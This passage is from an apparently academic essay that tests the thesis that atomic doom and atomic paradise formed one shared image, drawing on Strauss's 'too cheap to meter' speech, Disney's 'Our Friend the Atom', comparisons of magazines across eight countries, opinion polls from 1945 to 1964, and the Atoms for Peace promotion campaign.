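The death is also missing from the plot of *Dawn Over Zero* (Laurence, 1946). Laurence told the story of the bomb as a play in which German society collapses at the end of the first act and the scientists succeed in the second. He compared the New Mexico test to a rehearsal and the attack on Japan to the grand finale. Although the title refers to a dawn, the plot ends with the enemy's defeat and is about winning a war.

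William Laurence kept returning to the image of a beginning. Undark's *‘Atomic Bill’ and the Birth of the Bomb* (2017) describes how he and fourteen other reporters watched a nuclear test from a ship's bridge in the Pacific in May 1956. The explosion was about 40 miles away, and he experienced it as the birth of a new universe. By then, eleven years after the first "new age" began, he had watched several such explosions.

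Laurence added the missing death only in 1965, when he reviewed a book about Trinity. Los Alamos Historical Society's *A Journalist at Trinity and Over Nagasaki* quotes him as writing that on that morning "the world we lived in came to an end", and that a new world, still in the making, was born. This is the clearest case of death and rebirth in the American material considered here, but it supports Weart less than it first seems to. Laurence wrote it two decades after the event, and he did not say that the new world was better. His account therefore has an equivalent of the alchemist's blackened metal but not of the gold.

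### A gift from God

Like Laurence with his biblical phrases, other Americans described atomic power in religious terms. According to Del Pero, the country singer Fred Kirby wrote the song "Atomic Power" one day after Hiroshima and sang that the power "was given by the mighty hand of God". In his announcement, quoted in Past Daily's *August 7, 1945*, Truman thanked Providence that the German bomb project had failed and threatened "a rain of ruin from the air". He later said that God had given Americans the chance to build a single human community "on the highest spiritual level" and with unlimited material facilities.

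Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) used the same idea. He said that a "Higher Intelligence" had decided people were ready for nature's secret, and that the Creator intended knowledge of the atom to serve mankind, not destroy it. Strauss's theology had a place for doom because people could misuse the gift. Doom would be a punishment for disobeying the giver, and people could reach paradise without passing through it.

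Truman's promise of a higher spiritual community resembles the alchemist's purification, but churchgoers already knew about gifts, stewardship and judgement. Farrell observes that the officials who planned the announcement consulted no clergy, so religious language entered the discussion mainly afterwards. Kirby used such language within a day, without the War Department suggesting it. If an older tradition shaped this part of nuclear culture, it was Protestant Christianity rather than alchemy.

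The religious view of the atom was also politically useful. If God had chosen Americans to receive the secret, they had less reason to apologise for using the bomb or to hurry to share the secret.

### Fallout and free electricity in 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Fallout spread far beyond the zone that officials had closed to shipping and covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The crew became ill, and one of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Weart reports that millions of Japanese stopped eating fish. In the United States, people began to fear that invisible dust would cause cancer, and then that it would harm children not yet born. Until then atomic doom had required a war, but now a peacetime test on the other side of the world seemed enough to begin it.

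Strauss was by then chairman of the AEC, which had made the bomb. He gave his "too cheap to meter" speech in New York on 16 September 1954, a week before Kuboyama died. The speech marked the twentieth anniversary of the National Association of Science Writers, according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*. Laurence was in the audience. He had helped found the association, as NASW's *Vincent Kiernan—Atomic Bill* notes. He later featured the phrase in articles and a book, and predicted that within a decade nuclear fuel would be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete with it.

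The passage containing the phrase begins "Transmutation of the elements, unlimited power" and ends with the conquest of disease and a much longer life. Strauss used "transmutation" in a list of what scientists had done in the previous fifteen years, beside tracer atoms and research on photosynthesis. By 1954 reactors were transmuting elements every day, and physicists had no other ordinary word for it. He expected people to live longer because they would learn what causes ageing. The passage therefore seems weaker evidence for Weart's thesis than its resemblance to the philosophers' stone and the elixir suggests.

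The passage also doesn't mention doom, even though it came six months after the Bikini test. Strauss ended it by calling it the forecast for "an age of peace", which was as much an assumption as a prediction. He had told the writers that a serious government body should not make predictions and that he was speaking for himself, but reporters quoted him as chairman. According to the NRC history, the trade journal *Electrical World* called the idea a "delusion" that would make it harder to explain bills to customers. James Ramey, who later served on the commission, recalled that nobody had taken the remark very seriously.

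### Isotopes in *Look* magazine

*The Utopian Promise of the Peacetime Atom* (Woodbury, 1955), a long article by the science writer David O. Woodbury, appeared in the issue of *Look* dated 9 August 1955, ten years to the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. It opens with the statement that "Our generation lives between Hell and Utopia", but is mostly about Utopia. The website History Matters, which reprints the article, notes that hopes for atomic cars and aeroplanes had died down by the late 1940s, while hopes for medicine and food survived. The article shows that the surviving hopes were easier to keep because researchers already had some results.

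The results came from radioisotopes, radioactive forms of ordinary elements, which reactors could produce cheaply. A living body absorbs the radioactive form just as it does the ordinary one, so a researcher can track it with a detector. Woodbury describes a patient in Boston who drinks a solution of radioactive phosphorus before brain surgery. The phosphorus collects in the tumour, a nurse reads out the rising numbers on a Geiger counter, and the surgeons know where to cut. Botanists were also using radioactive carbon to trace photosynthesis, and Woodbury expected this to lead to factories that would make food under artificial light.

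Plant breeders at the Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island irradiated oat seeds to change their genes and got a fungus-resistant strain in two years. Ordinary crossbreeding might have taken decades. A year after the giant ants of *Them!*, Woodbury mentioned without alarm that most of the altered plants were "monsters", which the breeders threw away. The radiation really did spoil many plants and yield an improved one, a result the breeders explained by chance mutation and careful selection.

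Woodbury admitted that atomic power could not yet compete with coal and oil, and expected the first small stations in places such as Greenland, where power cost ten times as much as in New York. He was much less cautious about the hydrogen bomb, and thought people would soon be able to set off hydrogen explosions of any size they wished. He also thought a piece of fuel the size of a match head could remove a good-sized hill. In fact, a tenth of a gram of the best fusion fuel would release about as much energy as eight tonnes of TNT if all of it burned, and in 1955 the only way to ignite it was with a fission bomb.

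Woodbury ended by saying that these dreams would come true and that "Only war" could prevent it. In H. G. Wells's novel, by contrast, war clears the way for the better world. Woodbury called isotopes the "peaceful descendants of the A-bomb", but in his account people would get the tumour scans and the better oats only if the bomb was not used again.

### The fisherman and the genie

Walt Disney's *Our Friend the Atom* first aired on television on 23 January 1957, after a book of the same title. Heinz Haber, a German physicist whom Disney employed as a science adviser, wrote the book and presented the film. According to Animation World Network's *Disney's Atomic Fleet*, Disney made the film with help from the US Navy and General Dynamics, which built the first nuclear submarine. The film served President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace campaign.

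Haber built *Our Friend the Atom* around a tale from the *Arabian Nights*. A fisherman opens a sealed vessel he has pulled up, and a huge genie comes out and announces that, after centuries of captivity, he will kill whoever freed him. The fisherman pretends not to believe that so large a creature could have fitted inside. When the genie goes back in to prove it, the fisherman shuts the vessel and will release him only in exchange for three wishes. Haber tells the audience that the vessel is uranium and the fisherman is the scientists. In the narration, as printed in Flashbak's article *Our Friend The Atom*, he promises to show how the genie "first threatened to kill" and how people finally harnessed it.

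The animators used the same genie to represent atomic doom and atomic paradise. Christopher Fite, a historian of science, describes the scenes in *Science, Magic, and the Atom in Tomorrowland*, published in Genealogies of Modernity. After film of a real bomb test, the genie rises out of the mushroom cloud with folded arms and looks down on the world. A few minutes later, he appears in a cloud above a drawing of a reactor, looks straight at the viewers and bows.

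The book's three wishes are for power, then food and health, and finally peace. The text in Gizmodo's *Our Friend the Atom (Book, 1956)* warns that if the third wish is unwise, people may lose everything they gained from the others. Owens (2008) notes that dark pictures of the first meeting with the genie recur throughout a book meant to be about progress. In the prologue, quoted in The Marginalian's *Our Friend the Atom* (2013), Haber calls the atom "a superb villain" so far in an unfinished story.

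Fite thinks the film makes atomic energy look like "the ultimate transmutation of matter", with isotopes that sparkle like Tinker Bell's dust. This is a fair description of the magical style, but the genie himself never dies or improves. He is as strong and dangerous at the reactor as he was in the mushroom cloud, and he bows because someone has outwitted him. He belongs with Weart's monstrous creatures, and the film is good evidence that this old image was still in use in 1957. It is evidence against the stronger claim that people thought of doom and paradise as stages in one process, because the fisherman gets his wishes by escaping death.

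Disney chose the plot that suited his message. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had used the same genie several years earlier to argue the opposite: "When a djinnee is found in a bottle, it had better be left there." Fite also points out that Disney could have used other stories, including "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," which the studio had filmed in 1940, but they end badly for people who release powers they can't control.

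Fite's more serious objection is that giving the atom a will of its own shifts blame from governments to the atom. The genie both threatens and serves, so viewers have no reason to ask who ordered the tests in the film clips. Disney's foreword also makes it easier to overlook the government's role by citing the *Nautilus*, a United States Navy submarine, as proof of the atom's "useful power."

### How the promise shrank

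Strauss, Woodbury and Disney all presented their visions of atomic paradise after the Bikini test, and for several years visions of doom and paradise grew stronger together. Ten days before Strauss's speech, Eisenhower waved what the publicity called a magic wand on television and sent a radio signal to a bulldozer at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, to start work on the country's first commercial nuclear power station. Stauber and Rampton put the cost of its electricity at ten times the usual price.

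In 1957, the year of Disney's broadcast, experts at Brookhaven, where the improved oats came from, estimated that the worst accident at a small reactor upwind of a large city could kill 3,400 people. Private insurers had refused to cover the risk, and Congress passed a law that year limiting what a power company would have to pay after an accident. The industry's supporters stopped talking about electricity too cheap to meter and began to promise that nuclear power would someday be "competitive in cost" with coal. By the early 1960s, Del Pero writes, only a handful of private plants were supplying power.

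Weart attributes the public's change of mind to fallout, but fallout better explains why the fear grew than why the promise shrank. Del Pero finds that slow technical progress and high costs held reactors back more than early protests did. Forecasters in 1954 had attached dates to their predictions, and by 1960 readers could check them against their electricity bills.

Some people's hopes for nuclear energy remained as large as before. In 1962 the radical students who wrote the Port Huron Statement imagined breaking up "monster cities" into small nuclear-powered communities. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC through most of the 1960s, praised the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, as a "nuclear Goddess of Fertility". Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* describes him urging the people of Richland, Washington, near the Hanford site that made the plutonium for the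 Nagasaki bomb, to dream of a great atomic complex called a "Nuplex".

Power companies ordered 22 reactors between 1955 and 1965, when talk of an atomic paradise was at its peak or just starting to fade. They committed to 68 more between 1966 and 1968. By then reactor builders were competing for orders, the government was heavily subsidising the plants, and many people hoped nuclear power would reduce air pollution.

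## How widely was the pair shared, across countries and among ordinary people?

Between 1945 and 1965, magazine readers in the Netherlands, Japan and India saw many of the same atomic photographs as readers in the United States. Editors bought pictures from the same international agencies and imitated successful weeklies such as *Life*. If people in many countries also shared the visions of atomic doom and atomic paradise, one possible reason is that they had an old image in common, as Spencer Weart's thesis implies. Another is that they had seen many of the same magazine photographs.

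The best evidence on this comes from *The Nuclear Age in Popular Media*, van Lente's edited comparison of eight countries. Its contributors went through every issue of at least one leading illustrated weekly per country, about a thousand issues each, and counted how often the magazines covered four themes: the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nuclear weapons, peaceful nuclear technology, and the protest movement.

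They then analysed the stories and pictures with three concepts from literary studies. An opposition is a contrast, such as promise and doom. A metaphor connects the atom with something familiar, as when writers placed mankind at a crossroads. In metonymy, a part represents the whole. A photograph of a mushroom cloud, for example, could represent a whole nuclear attack and make it look like a natural event, with no victims and nobody to blame. Pictures could also contradict the text beside them. Some articles about atomic medicine promised cures, but their photographs showed doctors in heavy protective gear.

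### One Germany, two magazines

According to Abe's (2013) review of the volume, Sonja Schmid found that the editors of the Soviet weekly *Ogonyok* considered nuclear events interesting only if they could relate them to the construction of communism. They linked peaceful nuclear technology to Soviet disarmament proposals and contrasted warmongering capitalist countries with a peace-loving Soviet Union. *Ogonyok*'s readers therefore met both atomic doom, which came from capitalism, and atomic paradise, which came from communism. They could hope to reach the paradise without an atomic war.

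Germany offers something close to a controlled comparison, because East and West Germans had lived in one country until 1945 and grown up with the same stories, including that of Faust, the scholar who makes a pact with the devil. Dolores Augustine found that magazines in the two states treated the atom differently. The East German *Neue Berliner Illustrierte* promoted utopian visions of nuclear power and equated its progress with the spread of socialism, while *Stern*, in West Germany, concentrated on weapons and the danger of war. This difference suggests that old images did not determine what people expected from the atom.

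Politics explains much of this difference. In East Germany, as in the Soviet Union, the ruling party controlled the press. West Germany had American short-range nuclear weapons on its soil from 1953. In 1955 a military exercise called Carte Blanche simulated a Soviet attack on the country, and newspapers then described what would be left of it.

Weart could reply that editors in both states drew on the same set of images and used the half that suited them. But if doom and paradise belonged to one structure, the editors should not have been able to separate them so easily.

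In Britain the two appeared together more often. Christoph Laucht found that even articles in *Picture Post* that praised nuclear energy frequently discussed its dangers. In the Netherlands, *Panorama* became strikingly pessimistic after the late 1950s, and its writers blurred the distinction between military and peaceful uses. Scott Zeman reports that the editors of *Life* presented nuclear technology as both a weapon and a peaceful tool, and never turned against it despite growing concern about fallout.

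### Hope in Japan and India

Hirofumi Utsumi found that the Japanese weekly *Asahi Gurafu* reflected a favourable public attitude to peaceful nuclear power. Japan was the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, and the *Lucky Dragon* affair renewed nuclear fears there in 1954. But at about the same time, the Japanese government started an ambitious programme of technological modernisation with a major role for nuclear energy.

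Japan's story looks the most like transmutation of all the national stories in the volume, because atomic bombs had devastated the country and atomic power was helping to rebuild it. However, Utsumi connects the hope for atomic power with a general belief in scientific and technological progress. People who wanted to live in a modern society could see reactors as a symbol of one, whether or not they linked the new prosperity to the destruction of Hiroshima.

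The *Illustrated Weekly of India* was highly optimistic about nuclear technology immediately after the attacks on Japan. Hans-Joachim Bieber attributes this to a consensus among India's elites, who after independence saw civilian nuclear technology as a way to modernise the country and leave behind the stigma of colonial rule. He also shows that the magazine borrowed symbols from American and British publications. Because of this borrowing, finding the same hopes in Bombay and New York is weak evidence that people everywhere carry the same image in their minds.

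The Indian case also shows how few people the evidence may cover. About 80 per cent of Indians could not read, and Bieber thinks most of the population knew nothing about the issue. The weekly reached people who followed politics. Van Lente suspects that most people in rural Africa and Latin America were equally unaware.

### Shared pictures and national uses

Across the eight countries, writers commonly treated nuclear war as a threat to the whole planet and peaceful uses as a benefit to all mankind. They also used many of the same metaphors and stories, including the one about the alchemist who pries into nature's dangerous secrets. But how much attention the hopeful and fearful stories got, and whom writers blamed or praised in them, varied with a country's energy supply, its position in the Cold War and the freedom of its press.

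Van Lente names four influences on such coverage: scientists, the governments and businesses that paid for their research, the media's own interests, and the stories everyone in a culture already knows. He therefore accepts Weart's old images as one cause among several. In their conclusion, he and Augustine argue that the movement of nuclear images and stories between countries eventually contributed to the end of the Cold War, but magazines from before 1966 can't show why it ended more than twenty years later. In *Nuclear power, popular culture and the rise of ‘global consciousness’* (2015), van Lente considers a related idea, that worldwide concern about nuclear weapons helped to create a political awareness across borders.

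Abe admires the comparison but thinks the contributors should have explained more clearly how they selected articles about nuclear issues. A broad definition of a nuclear article would add many passing references to the counts. Van Lente makes a similar criticism of Weart, whom he calls vague about methodology. Even perfect counts would show only what editors chose to print. Western editors had to please their readers, and communist editors also tried to make their magazines attractive, but people can enjoy a picture of an atomic city without expecting to live in one.

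### What people told the pollsters

Opinion polls come closer to what ordinary people thought. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) compiled results that polling organisations in several countries released in the last three months of 1945. Gallup has published an earlier result from its own archive, and HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* takes others from the Roper Center's archive. The table shows some of the American results, with the wording shortened. NORC is the National Opinion Research Center.

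| Date | Pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Gallup | Was the development of the atomic bomb a good or a bad thing? | Good 69%, bad 17% |
| December 1945 | Gallup | Do you wish the bomb had never been discovered? | Glad of the discovery 52%, wish it had not happened 34% |
| December 1945 | NORC | In another world war, how much danger is there of atomic bombs killing most city people on earth? | Real danger 83%, slight 10%, none 3% |
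| 1945 | NORC | When will industry put atomic power to general everyday use? | Within 10 years 48%, in 11 to 50 years 22%, don't know 26% |
| Late 1949 | Gallup | Which of these will happen in the next 50 years? | World war 81%, atomic trains and aeroplanes 64%, a cure for cancer 89% |
| 1957 | Roper | Will nuclear power benefit mankind? | Almost surely 20%, if we learn to use it wisely 56%, doubtful or certain that we won't 14% |
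| 1964 | Gallup and the Institute for International Social Research | Will nuclear power be a benefit or a curse? | Benefit 45%, curse 28%, both or neither 14% |

The first result probably reflects the end of the war more than views about the atom. Gallup's interviewers asked the question about two weeks after Japan announced its surrender, and 85 per cent of the same sample approved of the use of the bomb. George Gallup commented that the bomb had also "pointed the way to useful development" of atomic energy in the public's mind. That was his interpretation, since people had only said whether the bomb was a good thing.

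Approval soon fell, and Time later reported that only 55 per cent still thought developing the bomb had been a good idea. Meanwhile the share who wanted the United States to keep making bombs had risen from 61 per cent in May 1946 to 70 per cent. Apparently many people regretted that the bomb had been developed but still wanted the country to make more, which makes sense if they expected other countries to have it soon.

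Expectations of atomic power were widespread but not especially strong. In October 1945, only 37 per cent of Canadians expected atomic power to supply industry within ten years, and 39 per cent were undecided. When Gallup asked Americans that month to name the country's most important problem for the coming year, 42 per cent said jobs and 2 per cent said control of the atomic bomb.

### "I let the government worry about it"

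In 1946 a committee of the American Social Science Research Council arranged a more thorough study. Interviewers questioned people in June and August, before and after that summer's bomb tests at Bikini. The study combined an ordinary poll with intensive interviews in which people explained their answers. Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues presented the findings in *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (1947), and Cottrell and Eberhart followed with the book *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (1948).

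Eberhart (1947) summarised the intensive interviews for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Ninety-eight per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb, although a third could not say what the United Nations was for. Almost everyone described the bomb as immensely destructive. But when interviewers asked how worried people in the country were, and then "How about yourself?", half said they themselves were not worried at all and only a quarter admitted that they were.

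Only one in seven of the unworried half argued that the bomb was no threat to the country. The others said they could do nothing about it, were too busy, or left such things to scientists and the government. One person compared it to living in a country with earthquakes, where there is no point in lying awake every night. Another, who was picking apples for a dollar a bushel, saw no reason to worry.

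Eberhart's explanation is that most people give little thought to any public issue that doesn't touch their daily lives. This is simpler than supposing, as a psychologist might, that these people were hiding their fear from themselves. A later survey, which the sociologist Samuel Stouffer directed in the summer of 1954, a few months after the Bikini test, supports her. According to The Harvard Crimson, it polled 6,500 Americans and found that an overwhelming majority were worried only about personal problems.

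Eberhart found that people drew comfort from the danger itself in two ways. Well over a third believed that the United States would develop a defence before any other country could make the bomb, reasoning that scientists who could invent such a weapon could also invent protection against it. Many others thought the bomb was so terrible that no government would dare start a war. This belief was already common in October 1945, when 47 per cent of Americans and 52 per cent of Britons told pollsters that the discovery had made another world war less likely. Only 18 per cent of Americans and 12 per cent of Britons thought it had made one more likely.

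The belief in deterrence connects hope with fear more directly than anything in the magazines, because people expected the bomb's destructive power to bring peace. But they expected peace only as long as nobody used the bomb, whereas transmutation requires the destruction to happen.

### The same people or different people?

Compilations such as Jackson's, and the one Hazel Erskine published in the same journal in 1963, mainly give totals for each question, so they rarely show whether a person who feared the bomb also expected great things from atomic energy. Sometimes, however, the totals are high enough that some people must have held both views.

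In the Gallup poll of late 1949, 81 per cent expected another world war within fifty years and 64 per cent expected atomic trains and aeroplanes. At least 45 per cent must have expected both, because only 19 per cent did not expect a war (64 − 19 = 45). By the same calculation, at least 70 per cent expected both a world war and a cure for cancer.

So a large part of the public, probably more than half, expected both war and atomic progress. These expectations fell short of atomic doom and atomic paradise. A world war need not end civilisation, an atomic train is a modest advance, and people could expect a cure for cancer without thinking it would come from the atom. They also did not believe in every marvel, since only 16 per cent thought rockets would carry men to the Moon or Mars by 2000.

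The wording of a question can make the same public look ambivalent or divided. In 1957, 56 per cent of people polled by Roper chose the answer that nuclear power could help mankind "if we learn to use it wisely". They accepted both the promise and the danger, much as President Truman had when he described a choice between them. When pollsters asked in 1964 whether nuclear power would be a benefit or a curse, most people picked one, so the country seemed split between a hopeful camp and a smaller fearful one. Gallup's question of the late 1940s, whether atomic energy would do more good than harm, had the same drawback, because a person who answered "more good" might still have expected a great deal of harm.

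Hopes and fears also differed between groups. In 1949, Science News ran an article headlined *Men More Hopeful than Women about Atom Energy*. Two years later, Gallup asked people how safe they would feel in their own community during an atomic war. Half said unsafe and 42 per cent said safe. Fear was much more common in large cities, which an enemy was more likely to bomb.

Some people close to the nuclear industry also think the public holds both views at once. *The two faces of nuclear energy*, a paper from the US Council for Energy Awareness, an industry group, traces promise and peril through polls from the 1940s to the 1990s. It concludes that people add new information to basic imagery that has persisted throughout. This is close to Weart's view, but Bisconti (2018), in *Changing public attitudes toward nuclear energy*, adds that the more people see of the promise, the more the peril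 fades. Weart drew nearly the opposite lesson from the Taiwanese campaign of 1989. Bisconti's view is more convenient for an industry that pays for advertising, but a single campaign is not enough to refute it.

### Gamson and Modigliani's forked road

The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied media and polls together in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They treated media discussion and public opinion as parallel systems in which people work out what an issue means, so they did not assume audiences simply absorb what they see. Their media sources were television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns.

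Gamson and Modigliani sorted this material into what they called interpretive packages. Each package has a frame, an idea of what the issue is really about, and a set of metaphors, slogans, historical examples and pictures, any of which can bring the whole package to mind. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, for instance, Time put the plant on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare". Big Think's *Going Nuclear* cites this cover as a device that instantly signalled the "runaway" frame, in which a technology has escaped human control.

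The progress package presents nuclear power as a test of society's commitment to technological development and economic growth. Those who use it tend to treat opponents as afraid of change. According to Gamson and Modigliani, the package had almost no competition in American discussion of reactors until the 1970s. Even the partial meltdown of the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966 received little national attention.

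They attribute this dominance to a dualism between war and peace. In the first decades after Hiroshima, commentators described nuclear energy as a forking road, where one branch led to destruction by weapons and the other to an end to human misery. The public had to choose between war and peace, and nobody seriously asked whether to build reactors. Peaceful nuclear energy looked safe because all the danger seemed to lie on the road to war.

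This account does not fit the one-image thesis very well. If the word "reactor" made people think of bombs and mad scientists, as Weart argues, it is strange that commentators could keep the peaceful atom so free of those associations for twenty years. The "devil's bargain" package joins hope and fear more closely, since people enjoy plentiful energy now and suffer terribly for it later. The image is old, but in it the plenty comes before the ruin, as in Frederick Soddy's story of the lost garden, and nothing better follows.

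The media may have missed some early doubts about reactors. In *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, Olds used a version of Gamson and Modigliani's method to study three decades of American opposition to nuclear power. Olds identified four successive packages, starting with "Pandora's Box", and concluded that the media do not report all anti-nuclear rhetoric. If so, some people may have connected reactors with disaster while national commentators were still praising progress.

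### Images in people's heads

The magazines show which images circulated, and editors would hardly have repeated a metaphor for twenty years if their readers could not understand it. But the magazines are weak evidence of what those readers believed. Even in the United States, Eberhart's figures suggest that only about a fifth of adults read news-picture magazines, the type that van Lente's contributors studied, though almost half had read about the bomb in some kind of magazine.

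Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, gives another reason not to treat published visions as public opinion. He reviewed more than 500 American surveys and concluded that public attitudes to arms control were fairly stable. He found no evidence that these attitudes had spread from political and intellectual elites. He also found that almost everyone was aware of nuclear issues but very few knew any details. People who knew so little could have filled the gaps with old images, as Weart supposes, but they could just as well have relied on trust in the government.

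None of these polls asked whether people expected a better world to come out of an atomic war, which would have tested Weart's strongest claim about the pair. The closest substitute is the language people used when interviewers let them talk. The people Eberhart quotes compared the bomb with earthquakes, bullets and the "block-buster" bombs of the recent war, and some said it could not leave anyone "killed any deader". They did not mention alchemists, Frankenstein or the Last Judgement. But Eberhart chose these remarks to explain why people were not worried, and the quarter who were worried may have talked differently.

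## Was atomic hope the twin of fear, a remedy for it, or a product of promotion?

Americans who told interviewers in 1946 that the bomb did not worry them didn't list cheap power or atomic medicine among their main reasons. This fits poorly with the explanation that people dreamed of an atomic paradise to ease their fear of the bomb.

Two other explanations compete with Spencer Weart's thesis that atomic hope and fear came from one image. Officials and companies may have created the hope through promotion to win support, or people who knew how much energy atoms hold may simply have worked out that it could do great good and great harm.

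### A painkiller for terror

The best-known argument that atomic hope consoled people comes from the American historian Paul Boyer's *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), a study of American thought between 1945 and 1950 that draws on cartoons, polls, radio programmes and song lyrics. Boyer gave his chapters on atomic cars and cancer cures the title "Anodyne to Terror: Fantasies of a Techno-Atomic Utopia" (an anodyne is a painkiller). One of these chapters is about the "psychological function" of such visions, and another is subtitled "The Search for a Silver Lining".

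In *Fallout*, a later collection of his essays, Boyer (1998) argues that Americans eased their fear through a "psychological trade-off", in which glowing images of a benign atom hid and partly neutralised dark images of a destructive one. In his view, they assumed, without quite saying so, that supporting nuclear power would make nuclear war less likely. He is writing about the years after the test ban treaty of 1963, but he describes the publicity of the late 1940s in similar terms, as a campaign against the public's "atomic phobia".

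If hope was a remedy for fear, fear should have come first, and Boyer shows that it came quickly. John Haynes Holmes, a New York minister, wrote soon after Hiroshima that when he heard the news he had known at once that "the final crisis in human history had come". On 7 August the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* warned that science might have left "an earth in ruins to the ants", and the *Milwaukee Journal* imagined atomic destruction spreading across the planet like a forest fire.

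President Truman was afraid even earlier, though only in private. Boyer quotes Truman's diary for 16 July 1945, when he first heard about the bomb test in New Mexico and wrote that machines were "ahead of morals by some centuries". Nine days later he wondered whether the bomb was the destruction by fire prophesied in the Bible. But by October he was telling Congress that atomic energy might prove more revolutionary than the wheel. At a county fair in Missouri, he promised "the happiest world that the sun has ever shone upon".

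Truman's fear came before his hope, but he also had a law on atomic energy to get through Congress, so his speeches fit the promotion explanation just as well as the remedy one. "The Sunny Side of the Atom", an hour-long documentary that CBS radio broadcast in June 1947, is clearer evidence that hope was meant to console. A publicist said the program was intended to counteract "the 'scare' approach to atomic education".

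Whether hope or fear came first is open to dispute. In its review of Boyer's book, Kirkus Reviews (1985) described an initial euphoria, which it connected with William Laurence's reporting, before scientists began to warn of doom. Boyer's dated quotations are better evidence than this summary, and they show fear on the first day. There were also signs of hope that day, since Truman spoke in his announcement of a new era in the understanding of nature.

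The greater difficulty for Boyer's explanation is that the hope is much older than the bomb. Frederick Soddy imagined his Garden of Eden in 1909, and in 1940 R. M. Langer promised readers of *Collier's* a classless society running on uranium. Neither could have been responding to Hiroshima. Boyer can accept this, because people may take comfort in an old idea that arose for other reasons. His explanation then covers why atomic hopes were so welcome after 1945, but leaves open where they came from.

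Even in this limited form, the idea that hope consoled people is hard to test. Boyer can say that people needed the remedy when fear and hope were both high, as in the mid-1950s. He can also say that the remedy had worked by 1967, when few Americans were worrying about nuclear war and President Lyndon Johnson gave a speech called "Nuclear Power: Key to a Golden Age of Mankind". But Boyer also lists other reasons for the calm of those years, including arms treaties and the war in Vietnam. When Gallup asked in 1969 about the country's most important problems, 63 per cent named Vietnam and 2 per cent the danger of nuclear war. Vietnam alone might explain why people had stopped thinking about the bomb.

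### Selling the atom under Truman

Boyer shows that the promotion of atomic energy was under way six years before President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, where those who favour the promotion explanation usually begin. The leading promoter was David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), who had previously run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a huge federal scheme of dams and power stations. Newspapers called him "Mr. Atom". In a 1948 high school graduation address that radio stations carried nationwide, he promised "one of the blessed periods of all human history".

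Lilienthal told another graduating class that the sun was "a huge atomic-energy factory", which made the atom sound harmless. He also corrected some of the wilder predictions in the press, so he was not simply trying to raise expectations. In Boyer's account, he believed that getting people to think about peaceful uses instead of the bomb was a social achievement, whatever the real prospects of those uses.

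The AEC and its partners aimed much of this material at schools and families:

- The Brookhaven National Laboratory sent out two travelling exhibitions with films and live demonstrations.
- In the summer of 1948, the AEC, General Electric and Westinghouse helped to sponsor "Man and the Atom", a month-long show in New York. Boyer places it in Central Park, but the International Disarmament Institute, which gives its opening date as 23 August, places it in an exhibition hall, Grand Central Palace.
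- The comic book *Dagwood Splits the Atom* (1949) explained chain reactions in 36 colour pages and ended with a quiz. According to the Science History Institute's *Dagwood Splits the Atom*, General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, helped to compile it, and schools received it free.

General Electric and Westinghouse were the AEC's main contractors for nuclear power, so they had a commercial interest in the show, while officials had a political one. In February 1950, two weeks after Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, Lilienthal noted in his diary that the president agreed "my theme of Atoms for Peace is just what the country needs". The slogan was in use almost four years before Eisenhower's speech, and both Lilienthal and Truman thought of it as something to give a worried public.

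Boyer believes the campaign worked. He reports that 61 per cent of college-educated Americans told Gallup in 1948 that atomic energy would do more good than harm in the long run. This one figure can't show that the campaign changed anyone's mind. In a 1945 poll, before the AEC existed, nearly half of Americans already expected industry to use atomic power within ten years.

### Eisenhower at the United Nations

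On 8 December 1953, Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that American atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and that hydrogen weapons had the force of millions of tons of TNT. He then proposed that governments give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, whose experts would use it for farming, medicine and especially electricity in regions short of power. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957.

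Eisenhower joined atomic doom and atomic paradise more closely than most speakers did, because he wanted to turn the substance of the weapon itself into a benefit. Every kilogram of it that went to the agency would be unavailable for bombs. He said that taking the weapon away from soldiers was not enough, and that people must learn to strip off its "military casing". This old image resembles the biblical promise that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares. In that promise people disarm first, so the better world can arrive without the burning that transmutation requires.

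The speech was aimed at the whole world. Nautilus' *The Disneyfication of Atomic Power* describes it as part of a "concerted American propaganda campaign" that gave the United States something positive to offer. In Japan, the newspaper owner Shōriki Matsutarō held a reception for a visiting promoter of peaceful atomic energy, with women in geisha costumes and a thousand of his employees shouting "Banzai!" A CIA document called the entertainment lavish "even by Japanese standards". Van Lente writes that organisers in many countries put on atomic exhibitions in the 1950s to distract people from bombs. On his account, the exhibitions were meant both to promote and to console.

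A chapter in Almiron and Xifra's *Climate Change Denial and Public Relations* (2020) takes the promotion explanation much further. Its three contributors, all critics of nuclear power, call Eisenhower's speech the first step in a massive public relations effort. They argue that the American government wanted to redeem the atom after Hiroshima and have an excuse for further military development, and that it ignored cost. They cite the researchers Arjun Makhijani and Scott Saleska, who searched government, industry and academic papers of the 1940s and 1950s and found no economic basis for the promises, only growing disappointment. C. G. Suits, the research director of General Electric, said nuclear power was expensive, although the public had been led to believe it was cheap.

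Suits's remark is good evidence that some of the promises were hollow, particularly since his own company was paying for publicity about the atom. It also counts against a purely commercial version of the promotion explanation. Electricity companies could not find a way to make reactors profitable and were slow to build them, so the government promoted atomic power more eagerly than most of industry did. The political version is more convincing for the 1950s, although the claim that officials never considered cost is too strong, since Truman had been cautious about cost in his first announcement.

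### Hope without a salesman, fear with one

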